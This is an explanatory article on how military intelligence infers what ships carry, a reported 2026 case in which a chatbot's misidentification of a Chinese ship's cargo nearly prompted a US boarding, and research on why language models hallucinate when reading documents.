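# How AI tools misidentify weapons-related cargo in military intelligence, and how the errors are caught

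## How military intelligence works out what a ship carries

Military intelligence services use artificial intelligence to read shipping documents, translate intercepted conversations, search public records and pick out objects in satellite photographs. They do this partly to work out whether a particular ship is carrying weapons, or the parts and materials for making them. The tools sometimes report such cargo where there is none. In one case, in spring 2026, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship led US forces to prepare to board it, according to CNN's account in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Such errors are easier to understand with some knowledge of how analysts establish what a ship carries, because the evidence was thin and second-hand long before they used AI.

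An analyst rarely sees a ship's cargo. Most manufactured goods travel in steel containers that the shipper usually packs and seals before the shipping line receives them, and a large ship carries thousands of them. So the analyst infers the contents from documents, broadcasts, conversations and photographs.

### What the papers prove

A ship's manifest lists its declared cargo. A bill of lading is the receipt a carrier issues for one consignment, with a description, a quantity or weight, and the names of the shipper and the consignee (the party due to receive the goods). The shipper supplies the descriptions in the bills, and the carrier generally compiles the manifest from those bills.

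Carriers can vouch for little about their cargo, and they write that into the bill of lading. On the standard form of NYK, a large Japanese shipping line, the carrier acknowledges receiving the goods "or package(s) said to contain the Goods". Such wording can limit the carrier's liability under American state law. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 25‑7‑301. Liability for nonreceipt or misdescription*, a buyer who relied in good faith on a wrong description can recover damages from the bill's issuer, unless the bill indicates that the issuer does not know whether the goods match the description.

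Shipping papers can describe very different cargo from what the containers hold, as in *Daewoo International (America) Corp. v. Sea-Land Orient Ltd* (FindLaw), which a US appeals court decided in November 1999. Daewoo had bought over a million plastic videocassette holders from a Hong Kong manufacturer, which loaded and sealed fourteen containers and declared a weight of 17,500 kilograms for each. The carriers relied on those declarations to issue bills of lading, without weighing or opening the containers. The containers arrived with their seals intact, but they were full of cement blocks. By then the manufacturer had collected its money from the bank and disappeared.

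Daewoo argued that the bills of lading proved what the carriers had received. The court held that a bill of lading is not even initial proof of what is in a sealed container, since nobody can tell the contents from outside. Courts do hold carriers to the weight on the bill, because a carrier can weigh a container. But the judges pointed out that a weight check might not have exposed the fraud, as the weights would have matched if the manufacturer had declared what the cement actually weighed.

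That ruling settles who bears a commercial loss, and an intelligence analyst works to a different standard from a court. But the analyst also cannot be sure from the bill alone what is in the box. It could hold centrifuge parts even if the bill lists tape holders, and it might not hold an alarming item that the bill does list.

An intact seal is only limited evidence that a container holds what its bill of lading lists. In *AUSTRACAN (USA) v. Neptune Orient Lines* (1985, via Justia), a customs inspector recorded an unbroken seal on a container that turned out to be 258 cartons short of the quantity on its bill.

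Carriers' disclaimers about cargo descriptions do not always appear in the customs manifest. FreightWaves reported that when carriers worried that a US Customs ban on the "said to contain" clause would expose them to claims, the agency told the TT Club, a transport insurer, that its Automated Manifest System rules covered only what carriers report to customs, not the wording of the bill of lading. The bill for a container may therefore include the disclaimer while the manifest entry gives only the description, and an analyst or program with only the manifest would not see the disclaimer.

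Customs declarations also include a product code. Most countries use the Harmonized System, in which six digits identify a class of product. The code is useful for sorting millions of records, and researchers have tested how well language models assign it. But it is weak evidence of what a particular box contains, because the declarant chooses it and the classes are broad. Subheading 8504.40, static converters, covers phone chargers, computer power supplies and some of the motor drives that concern nuclear export control officials.

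### Positions, conversations and photographs

Larger ships broadcast their position, course, speed, name and identity numbers through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system intended mainly to prevent collisions. One of those numbers, the seven-digit IMO number, stays with a hull even if its name, flag or owner changes. An analyst can use a few months of AIS data to work out which ports a ship visited, how long it stayed and whether it met another ship at sea. The crew enters some fields by hand, including the draught (how deep the hull sits), which the analyst can use to roughly estimate the total load. Crews can also switch the transmitter off or send false data. Even when an accurate track places a ship at a berth, the analyst can't tell from it which boxes on the quay went aboard or what was in them.

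Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and electronic emissions. It may be the only evidence of what a cargo is for, as when a buyer tells a freight agent the purpose of an order or asks him to describe it as something else. But an intercepted conversation is evidence only of what people said, and the speaker may be guessing, boasting, or using a trade name that means several things. Intercepts also often capture only part of the exchange.

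A human source, such as a worker who packed the crate, may be the only person in the chain who saw the goods. The analyst has to judge whether the source could tell one grey metal cabinet from another, and what the source gains by talking.

Satellite and aerial photographs show the ship, the cranes, the number and size of the containers on deck, and any cargo too big to fit in one. A close enough photograph shows the identification number on the side of a container, which can link the container to a bill of lading. Ordinary photographs can't show what is inside a closed container, so seeing the contents requires opening or scanning it.

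Much of this evidence now overlaps with open-source intelligence, meaning information that is public or commercially available. Companies sell AIS histories, trade records and satellite images, so an analyst can piece together a fair account of a voyage without any secret source.

Evidence about a ship's cargo is more useful in combination if the pieces are independent. The manifest, bill of lading and customs entry usually aren't, because they tend to be based on whatever the shipper typed.

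### Dual-use goods

Knowing what is in the box often doesn't tell the analyst whether it is meant for a weapons programme, because much of what these programmes buy is industrial equipment. Goods that have both civilian uses and uses in weapons programmes are called dual-use goods. For nuclear programmes, the reference list comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls. National governments adopt its entries into their own law. For example, the UK government (2025) marks them with the letter N in its control list.

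One entry in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) covers frequency changers, power supplies that can set the speed of an electric motor. Factories run machine tools with them. A gas centrifuge, the fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium, needs one too. The entry applies only to a unit that meets all of these conditions:

- multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more;
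- operation at 600 hertz or more;
- frequency control better than 0.2 per cent.

The power threshold is lower than what an old-fashioned light bulb draws, so whether a unit is controlled depends mainly on its frequency and precision, and a short cargo description is unlikely to give either. It will give a trade name, which doesn't help much. The technical notes to the entry list the names under which sellers market equipment that may qualify, among them generators, AC power supplies, electronic test equipment, variable speed drives and variable frequency drives. The words "variable frequency drive" on a manifest therefore fit a controlled item and a great many uncontrolled ones. The list also covers programs and encryption keys that raise an uncontrolled unit to the controlled specification, so one of two cabinets with identical hardware can be controlled because of a key that doesn't show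 in a photograph.

The list controls pulsed carbon dioxide lasers with an average output above 500 watts and pulses shorter than 200 nanoseconds, subject to a few other conditions. It leaves out the industrial carbon dioxide lasers that cut and weld metal, even though these are typically more powerful, running at 1 to 5 kilowatts.

Whether a large superconducting magnet is controlled can depend on its export documents. The list controls these magnets above a certain size, strength and uniformity, but exempts those that manufacturers design for medical imaging systems and export as part of one. The magnet can ship separately from the rest of the scanner, and from a different supplier, and still be exempt if the export documents clearly specify the connection. An analyst may not have those documents, and so may not be able to tell whether a magnet shipped alone is exempt.

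Even a full specification doesn't show who is buying an item or why. A 1,000-hertz drive is a plausible purchase for a factory that builds high-speed spindles, but less plausible for a fruit importer. *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-related Dual-use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2016), which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has since revised, sets out how governments should check buyers and uses. Before deciding on an export licence, a government should consider whether the item suits the stated end-use, whether that end-use suits the end-user, and whether the recipient has a history of clandestine procurement. It should also obtain a statement from the end-user of what the goods are for and where they will go. The guidelines also call for a licence for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear explosive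 programme. Whether or not an item is on the list, a manifest alone will rarely show if it is harmless or part of a bomb programme.

### From raw reporting to a commander's decision

The US Office of Justice Programs describes the intelligence cycle as the process of developing raw information into finished intelligence for policymakers, military commanders and others. Raw reporting is a single intercept, document, photograph or agent's account. Finished intelligence is an assessment in a standard format. According to Government Executive's *Producing Intelligence* (2003), the cycle begins with an official requesting a report; agencies then collect material from intercepts, informants and open sources, and specialists process it, for example by decryption, into a form that analysts can use. Analysts write the assessment, and the service distributes it. *What is Intelligence?*, a page by ODNI,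 the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists senior military commanders as customers, alongside the President and Congress.

A claim about cargo can lose its qualifiers as it passes from collectors to a commander. In a hypothetical case, a naval staff asks whether a freighter carries enrichment equipment. Collectors supply an intercepted call in which a trader mentions "the converters", and a manifest entry for forty variable speed drives, which the carrier copied from a bill reading "said to contain". A linguist translates the trader's word as "frequency converters", which is a fair translation but also a term on the control list. An analyst combines the two and writes that the ship is probably carrying frequency converters usable in centrifuges. Someone shortens that for a briefing slide, and the commander reads that the ship is carrying centrifuge components. Nobody lied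 and each change was small, but the claim has lost "said to contain", "probably" and "usable". The commander must now choose between watching the ship, asking the country whose flag it flies for an inspection, and sending an armed team aboard.

Provenance, the record of where each claim came from and what people or software did to it, protects against this drift. A stated confidence level also helps if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such judgements are right. For example, about 80 per cent of the findings that an analyst or a system rates at 80 per cent should prove correct.

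### Where AI now enters

AI software now helps with most of these steps. Much of the newer software relies on a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, which produces text by predicting what comes next.

After the 2026 air campaign against Iran, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, described how American intelligence uses AI. According to the piece, the National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, so analysts can sort through millions of intercepts and read only the relevant ones. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, applies image detection to pictures and video. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis expects AI to become an everyday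 "co-worker" within a few years, helping to draft reports and test conclusions. The piece also claims that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but it names none.

Military personnel outside the specialist agencies can use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched in late 2025. He promised that it would let them "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at all classification levels, according to Hindustan Times. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months, according to department figures in TechRadar's *'It almost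 started a war'*. Most of them were presumably not writing intelligence reports, but the figure shows how ordinary it has become for military personnel to paste a document into a chatbot.

The Cipher Brief describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for colleagues to validate the sourcing or approve the product. Those conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Tools that sort through millions of items also raise many alarms, and some are false positives, which are alarms about something that is not there. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Centrifuge parts are very rare among the world's containers, so a large share of the alarms about them can be false.

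### Three kinds of error

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. The word covers at least three different kinds of error, all of which people also make without software.

If a summary gives the forty drives' output as 1,000 hertz and no document mentions a frequency, the tool has invented the figure. If the data sheet gives 60.0 hertz and the summary gives 600, the tool has misread a correct record. Mistaking the freight agent on a bill for the buyer would also be a misreading.

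An unsupported conclusion is harder to spot, because every fact behind it can be correct. For example, a summary concludes that a shipment of drives is for centrifuges because the drives run at 650 hertz, the consignee once bought something from a company under sanctions, and the ship called at an Iranian port in March. But the frequency is only one of the conditions in the control entry, the earlier purchase may have been office furniture, and many ships call at Iranian ports.

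Different checks catch these errors. Searching the sources for the 1,000-hertz figure shows that it was invented. That search can miss a misreading, because the freight agent's name really is on the bill, so somebody has to open the original and read why the name is there. Neither check catches an unsupported conclusion, because every citation is accurate. Someone who knows about drives, ships or the buyer has to ask whether the same facts would look any different if the cargo were going to a pump factory.

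## The false report about a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The United States had gone to war vowing to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, as Hindustan Times points out, so commanders had good reason to take the claim seriously.

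Lillis and Cohen relied on anonymous sources, and some of their claims have more sources behind them than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives one of the fullest breakdowns:

| Claim | Number of CNN's sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
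| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Hallucinations of this type were not isolated | One |
| An analyst used a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo | No number given |

So it isn't clear whether all four sources vouched for the chatbot's part in the episode, or only for the military's response.

### From the manifest to a finished report

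The episode began when US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters for American special operations forces in the region, produced intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest. An analyst then asked a chatbot about it.

"Reporting on the manifest" could mean a copy of the manifest or a summary of it. A summary might omit wording such as "said to contain", and a chatbot that has only the summary can't restore it. The analyst could have guarded against this by obtaining the manifest and reading it before asking the chatbot anything.

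CNN's sources did not disclose what the analyst asked, and the wording may have mattered. If the question was whether any of the cargo could serve a nuclear weapons programme, rather than what the ship was carrying, the correct answer could be yes even for a shipment bound for a pump factory, because so many industrial goods are dual-use. With either question, a sensible follow-up would have been to request the exact manifest entry behind the answer and look it up.

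The chatbot produced the false conclusion about the cargo by combining open-source information with the government's secret signals intelligence. CNN could not establish whether the tool was a commercial product or a government one. Public chatbots have no access to American intercepts, so the analyst was probably using a tool on a classified network. Pasting secret material into a public chatbot would be a serious security breach, and the accounts of CNN's story don't mention one. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference between the two kinds may be small.

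Analysts routinely combine sources, but doing so can produce an error even if each source is accurate. Suppose an intercepted call concerned centrifuge parts on one ship, and the manifest of another ship listed electrical equipment. A summary that treated them as the same goods would be wrong. The people who collected the intercept could have told the analyst whether the speakers meant the Chinese ship, and a specialist in nuclear equipment could have judged whether the declared goods fitted the claim. The published accounts don't indicate that the analyst consulted either.

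The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of CNN's story, describes this as the kind of document that military officials trust. The rewriting could have introduced another error by dropping a "possibly" from the chatbot's answer. Nobody has said whether that happened. The analyst had the source material, the chatbot's answer and the draft, and could have checked for errors at this stage by comparing them line by line.

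Officials apparently learned of the chatbot's role only when they investigated, so the report presumably didn't disclose it, at least not prominently. A clear label would have given readers a reason to ask for evidence of the cargo claim before acting on it, though it would not have corrected the claim.

### From circulation to the halt

The analyst sent the report out, and it spread through the military. It isn't known whether a supervisor or a second analyst approved it first. According to TechRadar, there is no information about how anyone verified the assessment before it reached the people preparing the operation. A reviewer with the manifest and the intercepts would have had a fair chance of finding the error, but one who saw only the finished report would have had to notice that the claim was odd.

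The military then prepared to intercept the ship. According to *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a Substack post, two sources described the boarding preparations, and one of them and a fifth person described the aircraft. That is consistent with Israel National News, which cites two sources for the aircraft, and would mean that CNN had at least five sources in all.

The accounts don't show how close the boarding was to happening or what kind of aircraft were involved. They might have been patrol planes watching the ship from a distance, or helicopters with an armed team inside. Either way, commanders could have used the time it took to plan the operation to ask for the evidence behind the cargo claim. They had good reason to ask, because boarding a Chinese ship could cause a crisis even if the intelligence was right.

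Officials took a closer look shortly before the operation was due to begin. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped.

The accounts don't explain what prompted them to look. If US forces must recheck the intelligence before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though very late. If one officer happened to find the claim strange, the military was lucky, and a similar error might not be caught next time. CNN also reported that the government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, which makes luck somewhat more plausible. But a boarding operation could have its own review rules, whatever software the analysts use.

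### What is still unknown

Several basic facts are missing from the public record:

- the ship's name, owner and destination;
- what it was really carrying, which CNN could not determine;
- which chatbot the analyst used;
- what the analyst asked, and whether the analyst supplied the documents or the tool retrieved them;
- whether the analyst had any doubts about the answer;
- whether anyone approved the intelligence report before it circulated, and what level of confidence it gave;
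- who ordered the late review, and why;
- whether the chatbot invented a fact, misread one or drew an unsupported conclusion.

The published details are compatible with all three of those errors. Suppose the manifest listed forty variable speed drives. The chatbot might have invented centrifuge rotors that appear in no document. It might have misread the drives' trade name as a controlled frequency changer. Or it might have described the drives correctly and then linked them to a weapons programme because of an ambiguous phone call. Hindustan Times quotes CNN as saying that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". That perhaps points to a misreading, since it suggests there was a real entry to misidentify. But a journalist could reasonably use the same words for any of these errors, and "hallucination" is too broad a term to show which one occurred.

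The reporting from Hawaii might also have described the goods wrongly, in which case the chatbot could have repeated the mistake. CNN's sources blame the chatbot, but nobody outside the government can rule out this explanation without seeing the original reporting.

It is also unclear how anyone knows that the claim was false rather than unsupported. The boarding never took place and the accounts don't mention an inspection in port, so the officials probably relied on records. Records can show that a conclusion has no basis, but they are much weaker proof of what is inside a sealed container. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", and the reviewers may have had better information about the cargo than has become public. The more cautious reading is that they found only that the evidence did not support the claim, which was reason enough to call off the boarding.

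### How strong the evidence is

The outline of CNN's story is credible. Two named reporters spoke to at least four people, and the account includes specific steps that someone would be unlikely to invent, such as the second use of AI for formatting. The preparations to intercept the ship are the best-supported part of the story.

CNN's four sources are weaker evidence if they aren't independent of one another, though. CNN describes them as familiar with the episode, which doesn't mean they took part in it. Some of them may have read the same internal summary or attended the same briefing, and would then repeat any mistake in it.

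They may also have had reasons to talk. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes Cohen as telling CNN News Central that there was "some consternation inside the Pentagon" over how the military was adopting AI and the lack of consistent guidance. An official with that complaint would have a motive to pass on a dramatic example. This is a reason to be careful with the phrase "almost started a war", though it doesn't suggest that anyone made the story up. The phrase is one person's judgement, and it depends on how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened.

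The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on "specific intelligence reports, alleged operational planning, or ongoing military assessments" and that it is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

That reply neither confirms nor denies the story. The Pentagon's choice not to deny such an embarrassing story doesn't show that it is true, because a denial would invite questions about what did happen, and a general policy of silence applies to true and false stories alike.

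Three Democratic senators asked for an investigation, but their request doesn't add independent evidence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter as citing "a public report" of a "potential AI-hallucination", so they were apparently relying on CNN too.

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, a Chinese response in the state-run Global Times, also takes its facts from CNN. The newspaper quoted two Chinese specialists two days after the story came out. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for arrangements between the two countries to keep technological failures from becoming security crises. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. Neither identified the ship or added any detail about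 it. The lack of detail is only weak evidence against the story, since a ship's crew and owner might never learn that someone had planned to board it. As of early October 2026, neither government appears to have confirmed or denied the episode.

One of CNN's sources said that this type of hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence community since AI tools began spreading through the government. The claim is easy to believe given how much these tools are used. TechRadar reports that personnel entered tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil within five months. If one answer in a thousand contained a hallucination, ten million prompts would produce 10,000 such answers.

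But most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence, and an analyst who notices a wrong answer can discard it. The source's remark, as reported, includes no number of cases and no second example, so it doesn't show how often hallucinations get into finished intelligence reports or lead to military operations. It's also unclear whether the source meant errors that analysts caught or errors that reached commanders.

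### How retellings changed the story

Other outlets soon repeated CNN's story, and several made it more dramatic or more definite. Some of the changes resemble how a cargo description can lose its qualifiers before it reaches a commander.

The US military planned to intercept and board the ship, but several accounts made the plan sound more violent. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the military nearly "attacked" the ship, and the title of Brittiney V's post says the United States "Almost Struck" it. A newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted on social media describes a near "military strike". TechRadar calls the plan an "invasion" of the vessel, and The New Republic says the intelligence report almost started World War III. A boarding might well have led to violence, but a team that searches a ship can discover that its cargo is harmless, while after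 a strike that discovery may come too late to help anyone.

Descriptions of the alleged cargo also changed. "Components of a nuclear weapons program" could mean industrial equipment such as a power supply for centrifuges. TechRadar's headline has "nuclear arms on board", which would mean actual weapons. *Close call*, on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, says the parts were for Iran's nuclear programme. The more detailed accounts of CNN's story don't name the country, though Iran is a natural guess for a ship in the Middle East during a war with Iran.

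Some accounts specify what kind of mistake the chatbot made. TechRadar says it "invented" the cargo details, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says it "made up a conclusion". Either could be right, but neither outlet cites evidence beyond CNN's, which doesn't show what kind of mistake it was. The Maritime Executive also reports that the ship continued its commercial voyage. This is plausible because the operation stopped, but the other detailed accounts don't mention it.

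Some articles also overstated the number of sources. Ynetnews attributes the claims about the boarding preparations and the aircraft to all four sources, while Israel National News attributes each to two. Global Times attributes the words "entirely false" to CNN's "sources", and The Maritime Executive does the same with the claim that comparable errors had happened before, although each came from only one person. A reader who compared several of these articles might think that the weaker claims had gained support, but the articles all rely on the same interviews.

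The accounts also leave it unclear where the analyst worked. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) and Brittiney V both place the analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) and Hindustan Times refer only to a special operations command analyst, and Hindustan Times says the reporting on the manifest came from the Pacific command. The analyst may have worked there too, or at another special operations headquarters that received the reporting. In the latter case, the manifest information had already passed between commands before the chatbot was involved, and the analyst may not have been able to ask a colleague to see the original.

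## How a language model misreads cargo documents

Nobody outside the government can retrace how the chatbot made its error in the spring 2026 episode. But most chatbots that answer questions about documents work in much the same way, and researchers have measured how often they make mistakes.

### From the question to the answer

An analyst with a folder of shipping papers might ask a chatbot what a ship is carrying. Search software looks through the folder for passages that seem relevant to the question and copies them into the model's context, the text the model can draw on as it writes. The model then writes its answer in small pieces, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the analyst instead pastes a single manifest into the chat window, there is no search, but the model writes its answer the same way.

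An ambiguous question can cause errors, because the question often serves as both the search query and the model's instructions. For example, "What does this ship carry?" might mean the goods declared for this voyage or what the ship usually carries, and the model may answer one without mentioning the other.

The search often combines two methods. One looks for shared words, which works well for rare terms. The other turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search for "frequency converter" can also find "motor speed controller". Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, use both methods in a system that assigns Chinese customs codes. Their software retrieves about forty candidate headings from the tariff, and a language model narrows them to ten and then to three. When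 choosing the final three, the model also gets the tariff's legal notes, because a note can exclude a product from a heading that otherwise fits.

If the search misses a passage like that, the model may have no sign that anything is missing. The software might find the manifest line for some drives but not the data sheet that gives their top speed as 60 hertz. It might also return the papers of a different ship with a similar name. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in long conversations, treats such retrieval errors as separate from hallucination, since a model that accurately summarises the wrong passage hasn't hallucinated. Either kind of error gives the commander a false report, but a better language model wouldn't correct the search errors.

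Passages can also lose their meaning before they reach the model. Search software typically cuts long documents into chunks, which can separate a number from its column heading, or a list of goods from the words "said to contain" at the top of the page. Including more text can keep these together, but models tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long context.

The model then has to interpret the text. Manifests are full of abbreviations, and a wrong guess about one can spoil the whole answer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that was asked about "BVI noise", a sound that helicopter rotors make. BVI stands for "blade vortex interaction", but the system expanded it as "boundary value problem" and gave a consistent explanation of the wrong physics, which a non-expert could easily have believed. On a manifest, "VFD" could be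 a variable frequency drive, which might interest nuclear export control officials, or a vacuum fluorescent display, the glowing panel on a microwave oven.

### Why models guess

Many questions about a manifest can't be answered from the manifest, and the correct response is to say so. Models often give a specific answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation in two parts, one for each main stage of training.

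In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with what looks like an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Their sorting test is half true statements from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take it. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that

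generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both corrections are usually small after pretraining, when the model is well calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. So a model that often fails the sorting test will produce falsehoods at roughly twice that rate or more.

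The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model classifies a falsehood as valid, it has given that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate it. If it classifies a true statement as invalid, it has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other statements below the threshold, and most of it goes to falsehoods because they far outnumber true statements there. The factor of two appears because true statements and falsehoods each make up only half of the test.

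Some facts follow no pattern that a model could use to tell right answers from wrong ones. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The buyer named on a bill of lading is a similar fact. Nothing about forty motor drives reveals who ordered them, and thousands of company names would look plausible.

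Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time, though there is only one. Models process text in chunks of several characters, which makes single letters hard to count. A newer model that reasons step by step got the right answer by spelling the word out. Models may have similar trouble with container and part numbers, where one wrong character can identify a different container or product.

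Later training can also encourage such errors, although it is supposed to reduce them. Developers tune their models to do well on standard tests, and nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

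They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points. The 20 per cent guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 9, or minus seven points, on average, so the model does better to abstain. An answer with exactly a 90 per cent chance of being right would score zero on average.

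*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version in *Nature*, keeps the same two-part argument. The argument is persuasive about the incentives, but the 2025 paper doesn't test whether a model trained under the new scoring guesses less.

The theorem about pretraining also has little bearing on cases where an analyst supplies the manifest, because the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. The incentive to guess matters more here. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. The situation is the same when the analyst's manifest doesn't name the end-user.

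### Objections to the guessing account

Kalai and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

Another objection is to the definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, in which a statement is a fact if it belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from, even if it is false. The 2025 paper avoids part of this problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors, but cargo documents do contain errors. A chatbot that accurately repeats a false manifest is correct by the standard of its sources but still gives the analyst a false claim.

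*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines hallucinations as confident errors and argues that models should express as much doubt as they have, instead of having to choose between answering and abstaining. That would suit intelligence work, where "probably industrial, but the rating is missing" is more useful than "I don't know". But someone can later delete "probably" and report the rest as a finding, which is harder to do with "I don't know".

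There is also evidence that models make mistakes even when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. One example describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because his name often appears alongside relativity. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent for eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Many errors remained even when the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

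Hu and colleagues also tested the models on 500 everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. The Gemini model got 3.6 per cent of the choices wrong and the DeepSeek model got 36.4 per cent wrong.

They argue that a common association from training can outweigh a condition in the prompt. They support this with a theorem, but the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change how the model weighs the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are better evidence, and they suggest a particular risk with cargo, because articles about uranium enrichment often mention frequency converters and centrifuges together. A model might follow that association even if the data sheet in its context gives a frequency too low for the control list, though nobody appears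 to have tested this.

### How often models invent answers about supplied documents

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran a large test of what models do when the documents don't contain the answer. Roig's software invents facts, puts them in a database, and uses them to fill in document templates, so the correct answers are certain. The test includes trap questions about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about a field that a particular document leaves out. A model that gives a specific answer to one of these questions has made it up.

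Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Given about 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 English words), the best model invented answers to 1.19 per cent of the trap questions, and other leading models did so for 5–7 per cent. At 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate nearly tripled. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models that could handle that much text invented answers more than 10 per cent of the time. This is a reason to give a chatbot only the relevant manifest rather than the whole archive.

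These percentages apply only to trap questions, not to all questions. Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude. Documents made from templates are also tidier than real shipping papers.

An analyst who tests a chatbot only on goods listed in the manifest won't learn how it handles questions about goods that aren't listed. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports an earlier round of the same kind of test, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 88.3 per cent of questions about single documents correctly but invented answers to 30.4 per cent of the trap questions.

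Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, doesn't reliably help either. Many users set it to zero in the hope of more factual answers. In Roig's tests, zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60 per cent of cases, but most models invented less at higher temperatures.

Older figures vary just as widely. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 5,767 answers that six earlier models wrote from supplied passages. Human reviewers found at least one unsupported or contradictory span in 4.4 per cent of GPT-4's answers and 51.2 per cent of Llama-2-7B's. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of commercial legal research tools that sellers had advertised as free of hallucinations because they retrieve real documents. In that study, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of queries and Westlaw's tool on about 33 per cent.

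Newer closed models seem to do much better on some tests. *HalluHard* cites a hallucination rate of around 1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on LongFact, which checks the facts in long answers. But LongFact doesn't test how models read supplied documents, such as cargo manifests. No public figure exists for the tools that American intelligence analysts use, and the other figures vary too much to estimate one.

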